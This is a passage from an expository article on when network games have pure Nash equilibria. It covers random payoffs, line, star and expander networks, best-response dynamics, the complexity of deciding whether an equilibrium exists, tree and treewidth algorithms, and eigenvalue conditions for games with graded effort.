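| Between about ½ ln n and 2 ln n | Left open |
| Above 2 ln n by a fixed proportion | Tends to 1 − 1/e, about 63% |

In the first row, the network has only about c/2 links on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−c/2). The proof in the manuscript by Daskalakis and colleagues gives a better bound of e^(−c/16), because a lone link prevents an equilibrium only if its two agents play matching pennies. When the network averages one link, the two bounds are 37% and 88%. Both approach 100% as c approaches zero.

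With more links, the network contains many isolated pairs (two agents linked only to each other), any of which may play matching pennies. If the average number of neighbours is g, there are about (gn/2)e^(−2g) isolated pairs. The table shows what this means for a million agents, for whom ½ ln n is about 6.9.

| Average number of neighbours | Expected isolated pairs | Chance that none plays matching pennies |
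|---|---|---|
| 5 | 113 | Less than one in a million |
| 6 | 18 | 10% |
| 7 | 2.9 | 70% |
| 8 | 0.45 | 95% |

The last column is only an upper limit on the chance of an equilibrium, since other parts of the network can also lack one. Isolated pairs have nearly disappeared at eight neighbours, but the proof that equilibria become likely requires about 28 neighbours. Daskalakis and colleagues ask whether pairs that play matching pennies are the last obstacle to disappear as links are added.

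Above the upper threshold, the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the usual distribution for a count of many rare and nearly independent events. The probability is 37% that there is no equilibrium, 37% that there is one, 18% that there are two and 8% that there are more than two.

Suppose every agent has at least one neighbour who acts differently in two outcomes. Each agent then looks up a different part of its table for each outcome, so the event that one outcome is an equilibrium is independent of the event that the other is. On a well-connected network, this holds for nearly all pairs of outcomes. On a sparse network, many outcomes fail to be equilibria together, because an isolated pair that plays matching pennies rules out all of them.

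### Lines, grids and stars

The chance of an equilibrium depends on how the links are arranged, not only on how many there are. A line of 50 agents and a star, in which one central agent is linked to 49 others, both have 49 links. Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal (2007), in *The Impact of Network Topology on Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, found that an equilibrium exists about 4% of the time on the line, whereas on a star the probability approaches 75% as the number of agents grows.

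In a star, the outer agents respond only to the centre, so each of the centre's two actions gives one candidate equilibrium. A candidate is an equilibrium if the centre's action is a best response to the outer agents' actions, which has probability ½. With many outer agents, at least one almost certainly responds differently to the centre's two actions. Whether one candidate is an equilibrium is then independent of whether the other is, so at least one is an equilibrium with probability 1 − ¼ = ¾.

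A long line of agents is unlikely to have an equilibrium because it breaks into stretches that must each have one. An agent inside the line has two neighbours, so its table gives a best response to each of the four combinations of their actions. In 2 of the 16 possible tables, all four best responses are the same, so the agent has a fixed action with probability 1/8. The stretches on either side of such an agent don't affect each other. A line of 800 agents has about 100 agents with fixed actions. Many of the stretches between them contain two or more agents and have some chance of lacking an equilibrium, so the chance that they all have one shrinks towards zero as the line grows.

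Daskalakis and colleagues use a different argument, which covers grids and any other large network with a fixed limit on how many neighbours an agent has. They look for a linked pair that plays matching pennies whatever its other neighbours do. On a line, one agent must want to match the other, and the other must want to differ, whatever the neighbours on either side of the pair do. A pair inside the line meets this condition with probability 1/128. Pairs that share no agent are independent, so a long enough line almost certainly contains such a pair. The pair is also a short proof that no equilibrium exists, because a reader can check it from two agents' tables.

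In *How the Number of Strategies Impacts the Likelihood of Equilibria*, Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues (2014) found a small flaw in the published bound on how common such pairs are. Daskalakis and colleagues responded with a corrected lower bound of (1/4)^(2^d) for a pair whose members have at most d neighbours each. The conclusion about lines and grids still holds.

However, the bound explains little about networks of realistic size. On a grid, where agents have up to four neighbours, it guarantees only about a one in four billion chance that a given pair is of this kind. Yet in simulations by Ismaili and colleagues, the share of grids with an equilibrium falls as the grids grow, even at sizes far too small for the bound to explain the decline. A line of 50 agents contains 25 separate pairs, and the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is only 22%, but about 96% of such lines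 have no equilibrium. Most failures must therefore come from conflicts that involve more than two agents.

### Why expanders do better

An expander is a network in which every small group has many neighbours relative to its size. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the number of equilibria in a network of n agents approaches the same Poisson distribution if every group of k agents, up to a size of about n/α, has at least αk neighbours, and every larger group has the whole network as neighbours. Here α must exceed log₂ n by a fixed proportion. For 1,024 agents, log₂ n is 10, so each agent needs more than ten neighbours.

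To see why this is enough, suppose one outcome is an equilibrium and we change the actions of k agents. At least αk agents now face a new combination of neighbours' actions, and each is playing a best response to it with probability ½. The new outcome is therefore an equilibrium with probability at most 2^(−αk). There are at most nᵏ ways to choose the k agents, so the expected number of equilibria that differ from the first in exactly k agents' actions is at most (n/2^α)ᵏ. This is tiny when α exceeds log₂ n by a fixed proportion. If k is large enough that everyone has a neighbour who changed, whether the new outcome is an equilibrium is independent of whether the first one is. Equilibria therefore don't cluster, and an average of one equilibrium per game gives a 63% chance of at least one.

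On a line, changing one agent's action affects at most two others, so equilibria can cluster. A few games then have many equilibria, and most have none.

Smaller networks may need fewer links than these theorems require. Dilkina and colleagues simulated connected random networks of up to 80 agents and found that an average of six neighbours brought the chance of an equilibrium close to 63%. For 80 agents, the theorems leave open the range from about 2.2 to 8.8 neighbours. Because the simulated networks were connected, they had no isolated pairs, which are the main obstacle in sparse networks. In another experiment, they arranged agents in a ring, linked each to its six nearest neighbours, and then moved some links to random places. Moving about 30% of the links achieved most of the possible improvement.

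Giving agents more actions can also make an equilibrium more likely. Ismaili and colleagues prove that on any connected network with a fixed number of agents, the number of equilibria approaches the Poisson distribution as each agent gets more actions. In their simulations of rings of 20 agents, an equilibrium existed in 33% of games with six actions per agent and 58% with eighteen. For an isolated pair, however, the chance of an equilibrium falls from 7/8 with two actions each to about 63% with many, so more actions make a network of twenty separate pairs even less likely to have one.

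### Can agents find an equilibrium in a random game?

When everyone influences everyone, a random game that has a pure equilibrium usually has a sequence of best responses that leads to it. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, call a game connected if agents can get from every outcome that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium by best-responding one at a time. Connectedness in this sense is a property of the payoffs and is separate from whether the network is connected.

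Among games with independent payoffs, no ties and at least one pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected approaches 1.3% with three agents and 0.002% with four as the number of actions grows. As the number of agents grows, the share approaches zero however many actions each agent has.

The exceptions arise when few outcomes lead to an equilibrium. We can trace back from an equilibrium to the outcomes that are one best response away, then to the outcomes that lead to those, and so on. This search usually spreads until it reaches outcomes that are accessible from everywhere, but sometimes it runs out of new outcomes first. For three agents with many actions, this happens for about 0.8% of equilibria.

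With only two agents, at most one of them wants to switch after the first move, so there is only one path to follow, and it may lead into a cycle. The share of two-agent games that are connected approaches zero as the number of actions grows. With three or more agents, several may want to switch at once, and a different order of moves can lead out of a cycle.

A simple rule therefore works in nearly all of these games with many agents. In each round, every agent has some chance of revising its action, and those who revise choose a best response to the previous round's actions. If the game is connected, play settles at a pure equilibrium with probability one. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had proved that no rule based only on an agent's own preferences and the previous round's actions can succeed in every game that has a pure equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues show that the simple rule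 fails in few games, but their theorem doesn't cover how long agents take to settle.

The result also doesn't carry over to sparse networks. Suppose there are two separate pairs of agents, and each agent wants to match its partner. If the first pair agrees on +1 and the second disagrees, best responses cannot lead to an equilibrium in which the first pair plays −1. The game is therefore not connected, although the agents still reach some equilibrium.

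### How far random payoffs resemble real preferences

Independent payoffs are a useful benchmark because they isolate the effect of the links, though Ismaili and colleagues say they chose them for simplicity. But they make an agent's response to three friends who adopt a product unrelated to its response to four. An agent is a conformer if more neighbours on +1 never make it switch to −1. For an agent with four neighbours, only 168 of the 65,536 possible best-response tables, or about 0.3%, meet this condition. A population of conformers always has an equilibrium, however sparse the links, but random draws almost never produce such a population in a large network.

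In practice, linked agents' preferences may also be related. In the two-action model without biases, suppose each agent in a pair is equally likely to want to match the other or to differ, independently of what the other wants. The pair then plays matching pennies half the time, compared with one time in eight under random payoff tables. If influence is mutual, so that both agents want to match or both want to differ, the pair never plays matching pennies.

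*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) compares several such relationships for two agents. Its formulas give these expected numbers of pure equilibria.

| Relationship between the agents' payoffs | 2 actions each | 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Identical | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| Opposite, so one's gain is the other's loss | 0.67 | 0.0001 |
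| Symmetric, so the agents could swap roles | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Even partly shared interests can make equilibria easier to reach. Karelas and colleagues cite a result for two-agent games in which each pair of payoffs is identical with some fixed probability, however small, and independent otherwise. With enough actions, best responses almost always lead to a pure equilibrium. But in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) prove that if two agents with many actions and sufficiently correlated payoffs revise at the same moment, they soon alternate between two outcomes instead of settling at an equilibrium. In their simulations with three or more agents, play usually settled at an equilibrium.

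The assumption that no agent is ever indifferent also matters. If an agent is indifferent with probability t, each of its actions is a best response with probability (1 + t)/2, so the expected number of equilibria rises from 1 to (1 + t)ⁿ. In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) prove that the actual number of equilibria also grows quickly with the number of agents when payoffs can tie. They also show that if ties are rare, best responses reach an equilibrium with probability approaching one. In their games, all agents influence each other. Ties help much less on a fragmented network. With a 10% chance of indifference, twenty separate pairs of agents have about 45 equilibria on average, but the chance that they have at least one rises only from 7% to 18%.

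## How can one tell whether a given network has a stable outcome?

We cannot tell from the odds for random games whether a particular network has a pure equilibrium. It is easy to check a proposed equilibrium: we take each agent in turn, hold its neighbours' actions fixed and see whether it could earn more by switching actions. With 1,000 agents and two actions each, that takes 1,000 comparisons. Finding an equilibrium is harder because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes.

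Showing that there is no equilibrium can be harder still. Writing down an equilibrium proves that one exists, but there may be no short proof that every outcome fails to be one. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. A question in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other question in the class. No known method is fast on every case of an NP-complete question.

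### Few neighbours do not make the question easy

Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011, first published in 2003) proved in *Pure Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even if no agent has more than three neighbours or three actions. Like the later proof for public goods, theirs turns a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of up to three statements to be true. Each variable and each condition becomes an agent, and each variable is linked to the conditions it appears in. Every agent can play "true", "false" or "undecided".

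If the variable agents' choices satisfy every condition and the condition agents all play "true", everyone earns the highest possible payoff. If a condition fails, its agent does best playing "undecided". The variable agents linked to it then do best playing "undecided" too, which makes the condition agent prefer "false". Once no condition agent is undecided, the variable agents want to return to "true" or "false", and the process can begin again. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. Every link joins a variable agent to a condition agent, so the network is bipartite. The guarantee for contrarians on bipartite networks therefore does not extend to arbitrary payoffs.

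If influence can run one way, deciding whether a network has a stable outcome is NP-complete even when each agent has only two neighbours and two actions. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2010), in *Equilibria of Graphical Games with Symmetries*, credit this result to Grant Schoenebeck and Salil Vadhan, and add that the question is easy if each agent is influenced by only one other.

### Passing tables up a tree

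On a tree, which is a connected network without rings, we can tell whether a stable outcome exists by working inwards from the ends. We choose any agent as the root. Every other agent's parent is its neighbour on the path to the root, and its remaining neighbours are its children. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Starting from the ends, each agent passes its parent a table with one entry for each pair of actions that the two could play. An entry is "yes" if the agents further from the root can choose actions that leave the agent and all of them playing best responses.
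2. An agent at an end has no children, so its entry is "yes" if its action is a best response to its parent's. For any other agent, we look for actions of its children that their tables allow. The agent's own action must also be a best response to those actions and its parent's.
3. We test each of the root's actions in the same way, but without a parent. If at least one passes, the network has a pure equilibrium. If none does, it has no pure equilibrium.
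4. To find an equilibrium, we give the root an action that passed and work back outwards, choosing actions that the tables allow.

In a line of three agents, suppose agents 1 and 3 are conformers and agent 2 is a contrarian. All links count equally, there are no biases, and agent 3 is the root. Agent 1 must match agent 2, so its table allows only matching pairs. Agent 2 therefore always has one neighbour that matches it and keeps its action only if agent 3 differs, so its table allows only opposite pairs. But agent 3 has no other neighbour, so it wants to match agent 2. Neither of its actions satisfies both agent 2's table and its own preference, so the line has no pure equilibrium.

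If we add another conformer, agent 4, at the right-hand end and make it the root, the first two tables stay the same.

| Agent | Type | Pairs its table allows (own action, parent's action) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conformer | (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) |
| 2 | Contrarian | (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) |
| 3 | Conformer | (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) |

Agent 3 still has to differ from agent 2, but it is now willing to do so if agent 4 matches it. Agent 4 wants to match agent 3, so both of agent 4's actions pass the test. If agent 4 plays +1, we can work back along the line to find the equilibrium (−1, −1, +1, +1). Reversing every action gives the other equilibrium. Neither is strict, because the contrarian and agent 3 each have one neighbour playing +1 and one playing −1, which leaves them both indifferent.

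For a line of 1,000 agents with two actions each, the algorithm examines about 8,000 combinations of neighbouring actions. In general, the work grows with the total size of the agents' payoff tables, which is a limitation when one agent has many neighbours. Gottlob and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete even on trees if a formula or program specifies the payoffs instead of a table. In their proof, one agent checks whether the choices of all the agents representing variables satisfy a formula. If they do not, it plays matching pennies with another agent. With 40 variables, the checking agent's payoff table would have more than four trillion entries.

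The tables also cannot rule out that several agents would gain by leaving an equilibrium together. Deciding whether a tree has an equilibrium that no group would gain by leaving is NP-complete, even when every agent has at most three neighbours.

### Networks that are nearly trees

The same method works on networks with rings if we treat small groups of agents as units. We arrange overlapping groups in a tree so that every agent belongs to at least one group, every linked pair shares a group, and the groups containing any given agent form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth of a network is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1, because each group can be a linked pair. A ring of six agents has treewidth 2, using the groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6}. If all n agents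 are linked to each other, the treewidth is n − 1.

*Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* (Daskalakis 2018) sets out a method for such networks that Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou published in 2006. For any outcome, we give each agent a score of 1 if it is playing a best response and 0 otherwise. The product of the scores is 1 if the outcome is an equilibrium and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products over all outcomes counts the equilibria. Statisticians use products of this kind to describe probabilities on networks, and their standard algorithm for adding them up, which passes tables between groups of agents, can do the counting.

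To compute an agent's score, we need a group that contains the agent and all its neighbours, so the groups may have to be larger than the treewidth suggests. If the treewidth is k and no agent has more than d neighbours, groups of (k + 1)(d + 1) agents are always large enough. For n agents with s actions each, the computation takes roughly n × sʷ steps, where w is the number of agents in the largest group. The number of steps grows linearly with the number of agents but exponentially with the size of the largest group. The table shows the number of steps for agents with two actions and at most three neighbours.

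| Treewidth | Largest group needed, at most | Combinations of actions in that group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 256 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 million |
| 10 | 44 | 18 trillion |

These are upper limits, and a line of agents needs groups of only three. Even if the treewidth grows in proportion to log n, the amount of computation still grows only as a power of n, provided that the numbers of actions and neighbours stay below fixed limits. Finding the best arrangement of groups is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete question. But Daskalakis points out that fast methods can find one within a constant factor of the best, which is enough to keep the amount of computation to a power of n.

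Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, show the limits of this approach. Agents who influence nobody cannot affect whether an equilibrium exists, because they can choose a best response after everyone else has settled. We can remove them, then remove any agents who now influence nobody, and so on. If influence never runs in a loop, this removes everyone. Suppose a family of networks has a fixed limit on how many others influence each agent, and payoffs are unrestricted. Under standard assumptions about complexity, a fast method for deciding whether an equilibrium exists across the whole family is available exactly when the treewidth of what remains after these removals stays below some fixed limit. On other families, a fast method must use some special feature of the payoffs.

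### Payoffs that treat neighbours alike

One such feature is that agents care only about how many neighbours choose each action, not which ones. Brandt and colleagues study four versions of this symmetry in networks where influence can run one way. In all four, deciding whether a stable outcome exists remains NP-complete with only two actions.

| What an agent's payoff depends on | Same rule for everyone? | NP-complete with |
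|---|---|---|
| Its own action and the counts among its neighbours | No | 2 neighbours and 2 payoff values |
| Its own action and the counts among its neighbours | Yes | 2 neighbours and 2 payoff values |
| Only the counts, with itself included | No | 2 neighbours and 2 payoff values |
| Only the counts, with itself included | Yes | 2 neighbours and 3 payoff values, or 4 neighbours and 2 payoff values |

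The question is easy under the last symmetry if there are two payoff values and each agent has at most three neighbours, because only three kinds of rule are possible. Under one, everyone can play the same action and nobody gains by switching. Under another, either every agent wants an odd number of +1s in its neighbourhood or every agent wants an even number, which leads to equations modulo 2, as in the public goods game with alternating values.

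For the third kind of rule, suppose each agent produces one of two goods and is satisfied if both are available from itself and its neighbours. In an equilibrium, each agent must have at least one neighbour who produces the other good. If we keep moving from an agent to such a neighbour, the goods alternate, so we eventually go round a loop with an even number of agents. Conversely, if every agent can reach an even loop by moving from neighbour to neighbour, the agents on such loops can alternate and the others can choose their goods one by one. A computer can test for even loops quickly, though researchers took a long time to find out how. If each agent has two neighbours, the smallest network without an equilibrium has seven agents.

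The question is NP-complete when each agent has four neighbours and is rewarded if one, three or four of the five agents in its neighbourhood play +1. For two of the four symmetries, Brandt and colleagues also show that we can find a mixed equilibrium quickly if there are few actions. Finding a mixed equilibrium in these games is therefore easier than deciding whether a pure one exists, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

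### Conformers with several actions

Conformers on one-way networks can lack an equilibrium if some agents have different sets of colours to choose from than others. Apt and colleagues prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if all links count equally and no agent has a favourite colour. Their proof represents each condition of a logical formula with a copy of the three-agent ring that has no equilibrium. Each agent in the ring can also match an agent that represents a variable, and does so if the variable makes its part of the condition true. One such match stops the cycle of switching, and the remaining agents can then settle one after another.

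They also identify cases in which an equilibrium always exists and is easy to find.

| Network | Time to find an equilibrium grows with |
|---|---|
| Any network, with two colours | Agents + links |
| No loops of influence | Agents × colours + links |
| One ring, with at most two agents who have favourites, or at most two links with unusual weights | Agents × colours |
| A chain of m rings, with equal weights and no favourites | Agents × colours × m² |

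On a ring where at most one agent has a favourite colour, we let the agents revise in order, leaving that agent until last. By then, all the others are playing best responses. If the last agent switches, the next agent may copy its new colour, then the one after that, until the change reaches an agent who already plays the colour or cannot play it. The process takes at most 2n − 1 switches. The three-agent ring without an equilibrium has three agents with favourites and three links with unusual weights, one more of each than these results allow.

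An equilibrium can be hard to find even when one is known to exist. On mutual networks with two actions, one always exists, but Apt and colleagues cite a proof that finding it is PLS-complete if weights can be negative. That makes it as hard as any problem of improving a solution step by step until no single step helps, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. If all links have equal weight and there are no biases, improving switches reach an equilibrium quickly, because the number of links limits how often the potential can rise.

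It can also be hard to find an equilibrium with particular features. In *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, Simon and Wojtczak (2017) ask whether conformers have an equilibrium in which certain agents play given actions. With two actions, this is easy to decide if those agents must all play the same one. For +1, we use the dropping-out procedure to find the equilibrium with the most agents at +1, then check whether it includes all the chosen agents. But if some must play +1 and others −1, the question is NP-complete even when influence never runs in a loop. Agents whom nobody influences may be indifferent between the two actions, so their choices can represent the variables of a formula.

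### An order of checks

For a particular game, it makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks and stop as soon as one settles the question.

1. If there are two actions and payoffs are pairwise, test whether the network is mutual, possibly after rescaling, or has no negative cycle. Either guarantees an equilibrium, and the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of links. If influence runs in loops only inside separate groups, it is enough for each group to pass one of the tests.
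2. Simplify the game. Fix the action of any agent that has the same single best response whatever its neighbours do, and update its neighbours' payoffs. Repeatedly remove agents who influence nobody. If the network falls into separate parts, each part must have its own equilibrium.
3. Look for a short proof either way. A linked pair that plays matching pennies whatever its neighbours do rules out an equilibrium. A cohesive core guarantees one if the outsiders can always settle among themselves.
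4. Let agents revise one at a time from several starting points. If they stop, they have found an equilibrium. If they keep switching, this proves nothing, because an equilibrium may exist that they cannot reach from there. Daskalakis suggests random searches that favour outcomes with few dissatisfied agents, but these cannot prove that no equilibrium exists either.
5. Estimate the treewidth of what remains. If the groups are small enough, the table method gives a definite answer.
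6. If the groups are too large, try every outcome or use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of requirements. With two actions, trying every outcome is practical for about 30 agents, who have roughly a billion outcomes. For larger networks, Gottlob and colleagues show how to state the problem for a solver. Each agent becomes a variable, and its requirement is a list of the combinations of its own and its neighbours' actions in which it plays a best response. The solver can discard a partial combination as soon as it breaks one requirement, without trying all the ways to complete it. In the worst case, though, its running time still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

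## What does the network decide when actions are matters of degree?

Many choices are amounts, such as hours of study or spending on research. When actions are amounts, a pure equilibrium exists on every network if each agent's action lies between fixed limits and each agent has a single best response that changes without jumps as its neighbours' actions change. The rule that turns any combination of actions into everyone's best responses is then continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium, as it does in Nash's proof that mixed equilibria exist.

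Even matching pennies has a pure equilibrium under these conditions. Suppose each agent chooses a number from −1 to 1. The conformer loses the squared distance between its number and the contrarian's, and the contrarian loses the squared distance between its number and the negative of the conformer's. If the conformer plays x and the contrarian plays y, best responses require x = y and y = −x, so both play 0. The two-action game has no pure equilibrium because its only actions are −1 and 1.

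The network still determines how many equilibria there are and whether agents return to one after a small disturbance. If actions have no upper limit, it can also determine whether an equilibrium exists. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) treats all these cases with one rule. Each agent's target is what it would do alone plus or minus a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions, and the agent picks the permitted action closest to that target. If only two actions are permitted, the rule gives the two-action model.

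### Efforts that reinforce each other

Suppose each agent would make 1 unit of effort alone and adds 0.3 for every unit made by a neighbour, with no upper limit:

xᵢ = 1 + 0.3 × (sum of neighbours' efforts)

If agent i's payoff from effort xᵢ is xᵢ − ½xᵢ² plus 0.3xᵢ times the neighbours' total effort, the best response is 1 plus 0.3 times that total. This is a simple case of the model of peer effects in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006). On a ring of ten, everyone has two neighbours, so x = 1 + 0.6x and each agent makes an effort of 2.5. On a star of ten, the centre's effort is c = 1 + 2.7t and each of the nine tips makes an effort of t = 1 + 0.3c. Substituting gives c = 3.7 + 0.81c, so c is about 19.5 and t about 6.8. The star has one link fewer than the ring, but its total effort is more than three times as high.

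An equilibrium exists only if 0.3 times the spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of links.

| Network | Spectral radius | 0.3 × radius | Equilibrium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 each |
| Complete network of 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 10 each |
| Star of 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 19.5 at the centre, 6.8 at the tips |
| Star of 12 | 3.32 | 0.995 | 430 at the centre, 130 at the tips |
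| Star of 13 | 3.46 | 1.04 | None |
| Complete network of 10 | 9 | 2.7 | None |

To see where the condition comes from, suppose everyone starts at 1 and responds in rounds. The first round adds 0.3 to an agent's effort for each neighbour. The second adds 0.09 for each path of two steps, including paths that return to the start, and round k adds 0.3ᵏ for each path of k steps. The number of k-step paths grows roughly as the kth power of the spectral radius, so the additions have a finite sum exactly when 0.3 times the radius is below 1. Sociologists call this weighted count the agent's Bonacich centrality, and here it equals the agent's equilibrium effort.

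If the condition fails, no other combination of efforts can be an equilibrium either. Call the radius ρ. For any network without negative weights, we can give the agents non-negative weights vᵢ, not all zero, such that the weights of the agents who respond to agent j add up to ρvⱼ. On the star of thirteen, the centre has weight √12 and each tip has weight 1. Multiplying each agent's equation by that agent's weight and adding the results gives S = V + 0.3ρS, where S is the weighted total effort and V is the sum of the weights. When 0.3ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is larger than S for every S at or above zero, so no such S solves the equation.

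As Ballester and colleagues note, the condition also applies when influence runs one way. If the tips of a star respond to the centre but the centre does not respond to them, the spectral radius is zero. The centre then makes an effort of 1 and each tip makes an effort of 1.3, however many tips there are.

An upper limit on effort restores the equilibrium. If nobody can exceed 24, the centre of the star of thirteen makes an effort of 24 and each tip 8.2, while everyone on the complete network of ten makes an effort of 24. A limit can also leave several equilibria. Suppose each agent on the complete network has a target of −1 when the others do nothing, and efforts cannot be negative. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes no effort and another in which everyone makes an effort of 24.

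The strength of influence also affects which agent's removal would reduce total effort the most. Ballester and colleagues consider two groups of five agents, with everyone linked inside each group, and an eleventh agent linked to two members of each. If influence is 0.1 per link, removing one of those four members reduces total effort the most, by 3.28, compared with 2.92 for the eleventh agent. If influence is 0.2, removing the eleventh agent reduces it the most, by 41.67, compared with 40.33 for one of the four, even though the eleventh agent has fewer links and makes less effort than they do.

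### Efforts that replace each other

When an agent can use what its neighbours produce, their effort reduces its own. Suppose

xᵢ = max(0, 1 − 0.6 × (sum of neighbours' efforts))

This is a graded version of the yes-or-no public goods game. No one contributes more than 1, so an equilibrium always exists. A complete network of four agents has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone contributes 1/2.8, or about 0.36. A ring of four has three. In one, everyone contributes 1/2.2, or about 0.45. In each of the other two, one pair of opposite agents contributes 1 each and the other pair contributes nothing.

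*Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) explains the difference by the network's smallest eigenvalue, which is negative whenever there are links. If each link has strength δ, there is only one equilibrium when δ times the size of this eigenvalue is below 1. The smallest eigenvalue is −1 on the complete network and −2 on the ring, so with δ = 0.6 the products are 0.6 and 1.2.

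Their proof uses a potential function. On a mutual network, with gᵢⱼ = 1 for each link and 0 otherwise, it is

Φ(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ − ½ Σᵢ xᵢ² − (δ/2) Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

An outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no agent can raise Φ by changing its own action. If Φ curves downwards in every direction, it has a single peak and the game has a single equilibrium. If each agent i changes its action by εᵢ, the curvature in that direction depends on −(Σᵢ εᵢ² + δ Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ). When Σᵢ εᵢ² = 1, the lowest possible value of Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries gᵢⱼ. Φ therefore curves downwards in every direction exactly when 1 plus δ times that eigenvalue is positive.

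We can see the same thing by slightly disturbing the equal outcome. On the ring, suppose agents 1 and 3 each contribute 0.1 more and agents 2 and 4 each contribute 0.1 less. Agent 1's neighbours then contribute 0.2 less in total, so its best response rises by 0.12, which is more than the original change. The disturbance grows until two agents stop contributing. On the complete network, the same changes leave each raised agent with one neighbour up and two down, so its best response rises by only 0.06 and the disturbance fades.

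Agents who contribute nothing do not pass on a small disturbance if their neighbours already provide more than enough. When this holds for every non-contributor, the stability of the equilibrium depends only on the links among the contributors. In the unequal outcomes on the ring, the two contributors are not linked, so both outcomes are stable. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that every stable equilibrium has at least one agent who contributes nothing if δ times the absolute value of the whole network's smallest eigenvalue exceeds 1.

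The eigenvalue condition is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not always necessary. On a star of ten agents with δ = 0.6, the product is 1.8, so the condition fails, but there is still only one equilibrium, in which every tip contributes 1 and the centre contributes nothing. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, the condition is also necessary. Such a network always has an equilibrium in which everyone contributes equally, and above the threshold it also has one in which somebody contributes nothing.

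### Two-sided networks

The smallest eigenvalue is large in magnitude when the agents can be divided into two sides with many links between them and few within them. For any division of n agents into two sides, the magnitude is at least 2/n times the excess of links between the sides over links within them. For example, two networks can each have six agents, nine links and three neighbours per agent, but different smallest eigenvalues. In the first, every agent in one group of three is linked to every agent in the other, there are no links inside either group, and the smallest eigenvalue is −3. In the second, the agents form two triangles, each agent is linked to its counterpart in the other triangle, and the smallest eigenvalue is −2. If δ is 0.4, the first network has three equilibria and the second has one.

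Bipartite networks guarantee an equilibrium when contrarians choose between two actions, while other networks may have none. An equilibrium always exists when actions are graded, but bipartite networks are then the most likely to have several.

Bramoullé and colleagues apply this to research by firms that learn from one another. Two towns have four firms each, the firms in each town are linked in a ring, and δ = 0.4. If each firm gains a link to the other town, the smallest eigenvalue is −3, and the only stable outcomes have four firms doing all the research. If only half of the firms gain such a link and the others gain one inside their own town, the smallest eigenvalue is about −2.24, and every firm does some research. Adding links never raises the highest total contribution that an equilibrium can reach. On a ring of four agents with δ = 0.6, that total is 2, and linking both pairs of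 opposite agents reduces it to 1.43.

The same test covers mutual networks with both kinds of influence, with reinforcing links counted as negative. If all links reinforce, the smallest eigenvalue is minus the spectral radius, and the test becomes the one for reinforcing efforts. In a stylised model of crime, everyone competes for targets, but friends lower one another's cost of committing crime. With two separate groups of three friends and a cost of 0.75, all six people commit 0.041 units of crime each. At a cost of 0.875, the equal outcome is no longer stable. One group stops and each member of the other commits 0.042 units, so total crime roughly halves.

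### Tests for other payoffs

The potential argument requires mutual influence, at least after rescaling. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, drop this requirement and allow curved best responses and several activities at once. They compare two quantities. The first, κ₁, is the least that an agent's marginal cost rises when it increases its own action by one unit. The second, κ₂, is the most that a one-unit change in the weighted sum of its neighbours' actions can shift that marginal cost. There is exactly one equilibrium if κ₁ > κ₂w, where w is one of three measures of the network:

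- **Spectral norm:** the most that the network can magnify any pattern of actions. On a mutual network without negative weights, it equals the spectral radius.
- **Largest row sum:** the largest total influence on any one agent.
- **Size of the smallest eigenvalue:** this works only on mutual networks, and only if efforts replace each other. If agents choose several amounts at once, they must also all respond to their neighbours in the same way.

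The table shows how large κ₂ can be before each test stops guaranteeing a single equilibrium on a network of four agents with κ₁ = 1.

| Network of four | Spectral norm | Row sum | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Ring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-way star | 0.58 | 1 | Does not apply |

All three tests can be too cautious. The one-way star has no loops, so it has a single equilibrium at any strength. For linear reinforcing efforts, the row-sum test adds nothing, because the spectral radius that Ballester and colleagues use never exceeds the row sum. The row-sum test is more useful for games with curved best responses. In one of Parise and Ozdaglar's examples, competitors work harder as their rivals do, up to a point, and then become discouraged. If z is the average effort of an agent's rivals, the agent's best response is 1 + γz(5 − z), up to a maximum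 of 5. The slope is never steeper than 5γ and the row sum is 1, so any γ below 0.2 guarantees a single equilibrium. At γ = 0.1, everyone makes an effort of about 1.53.

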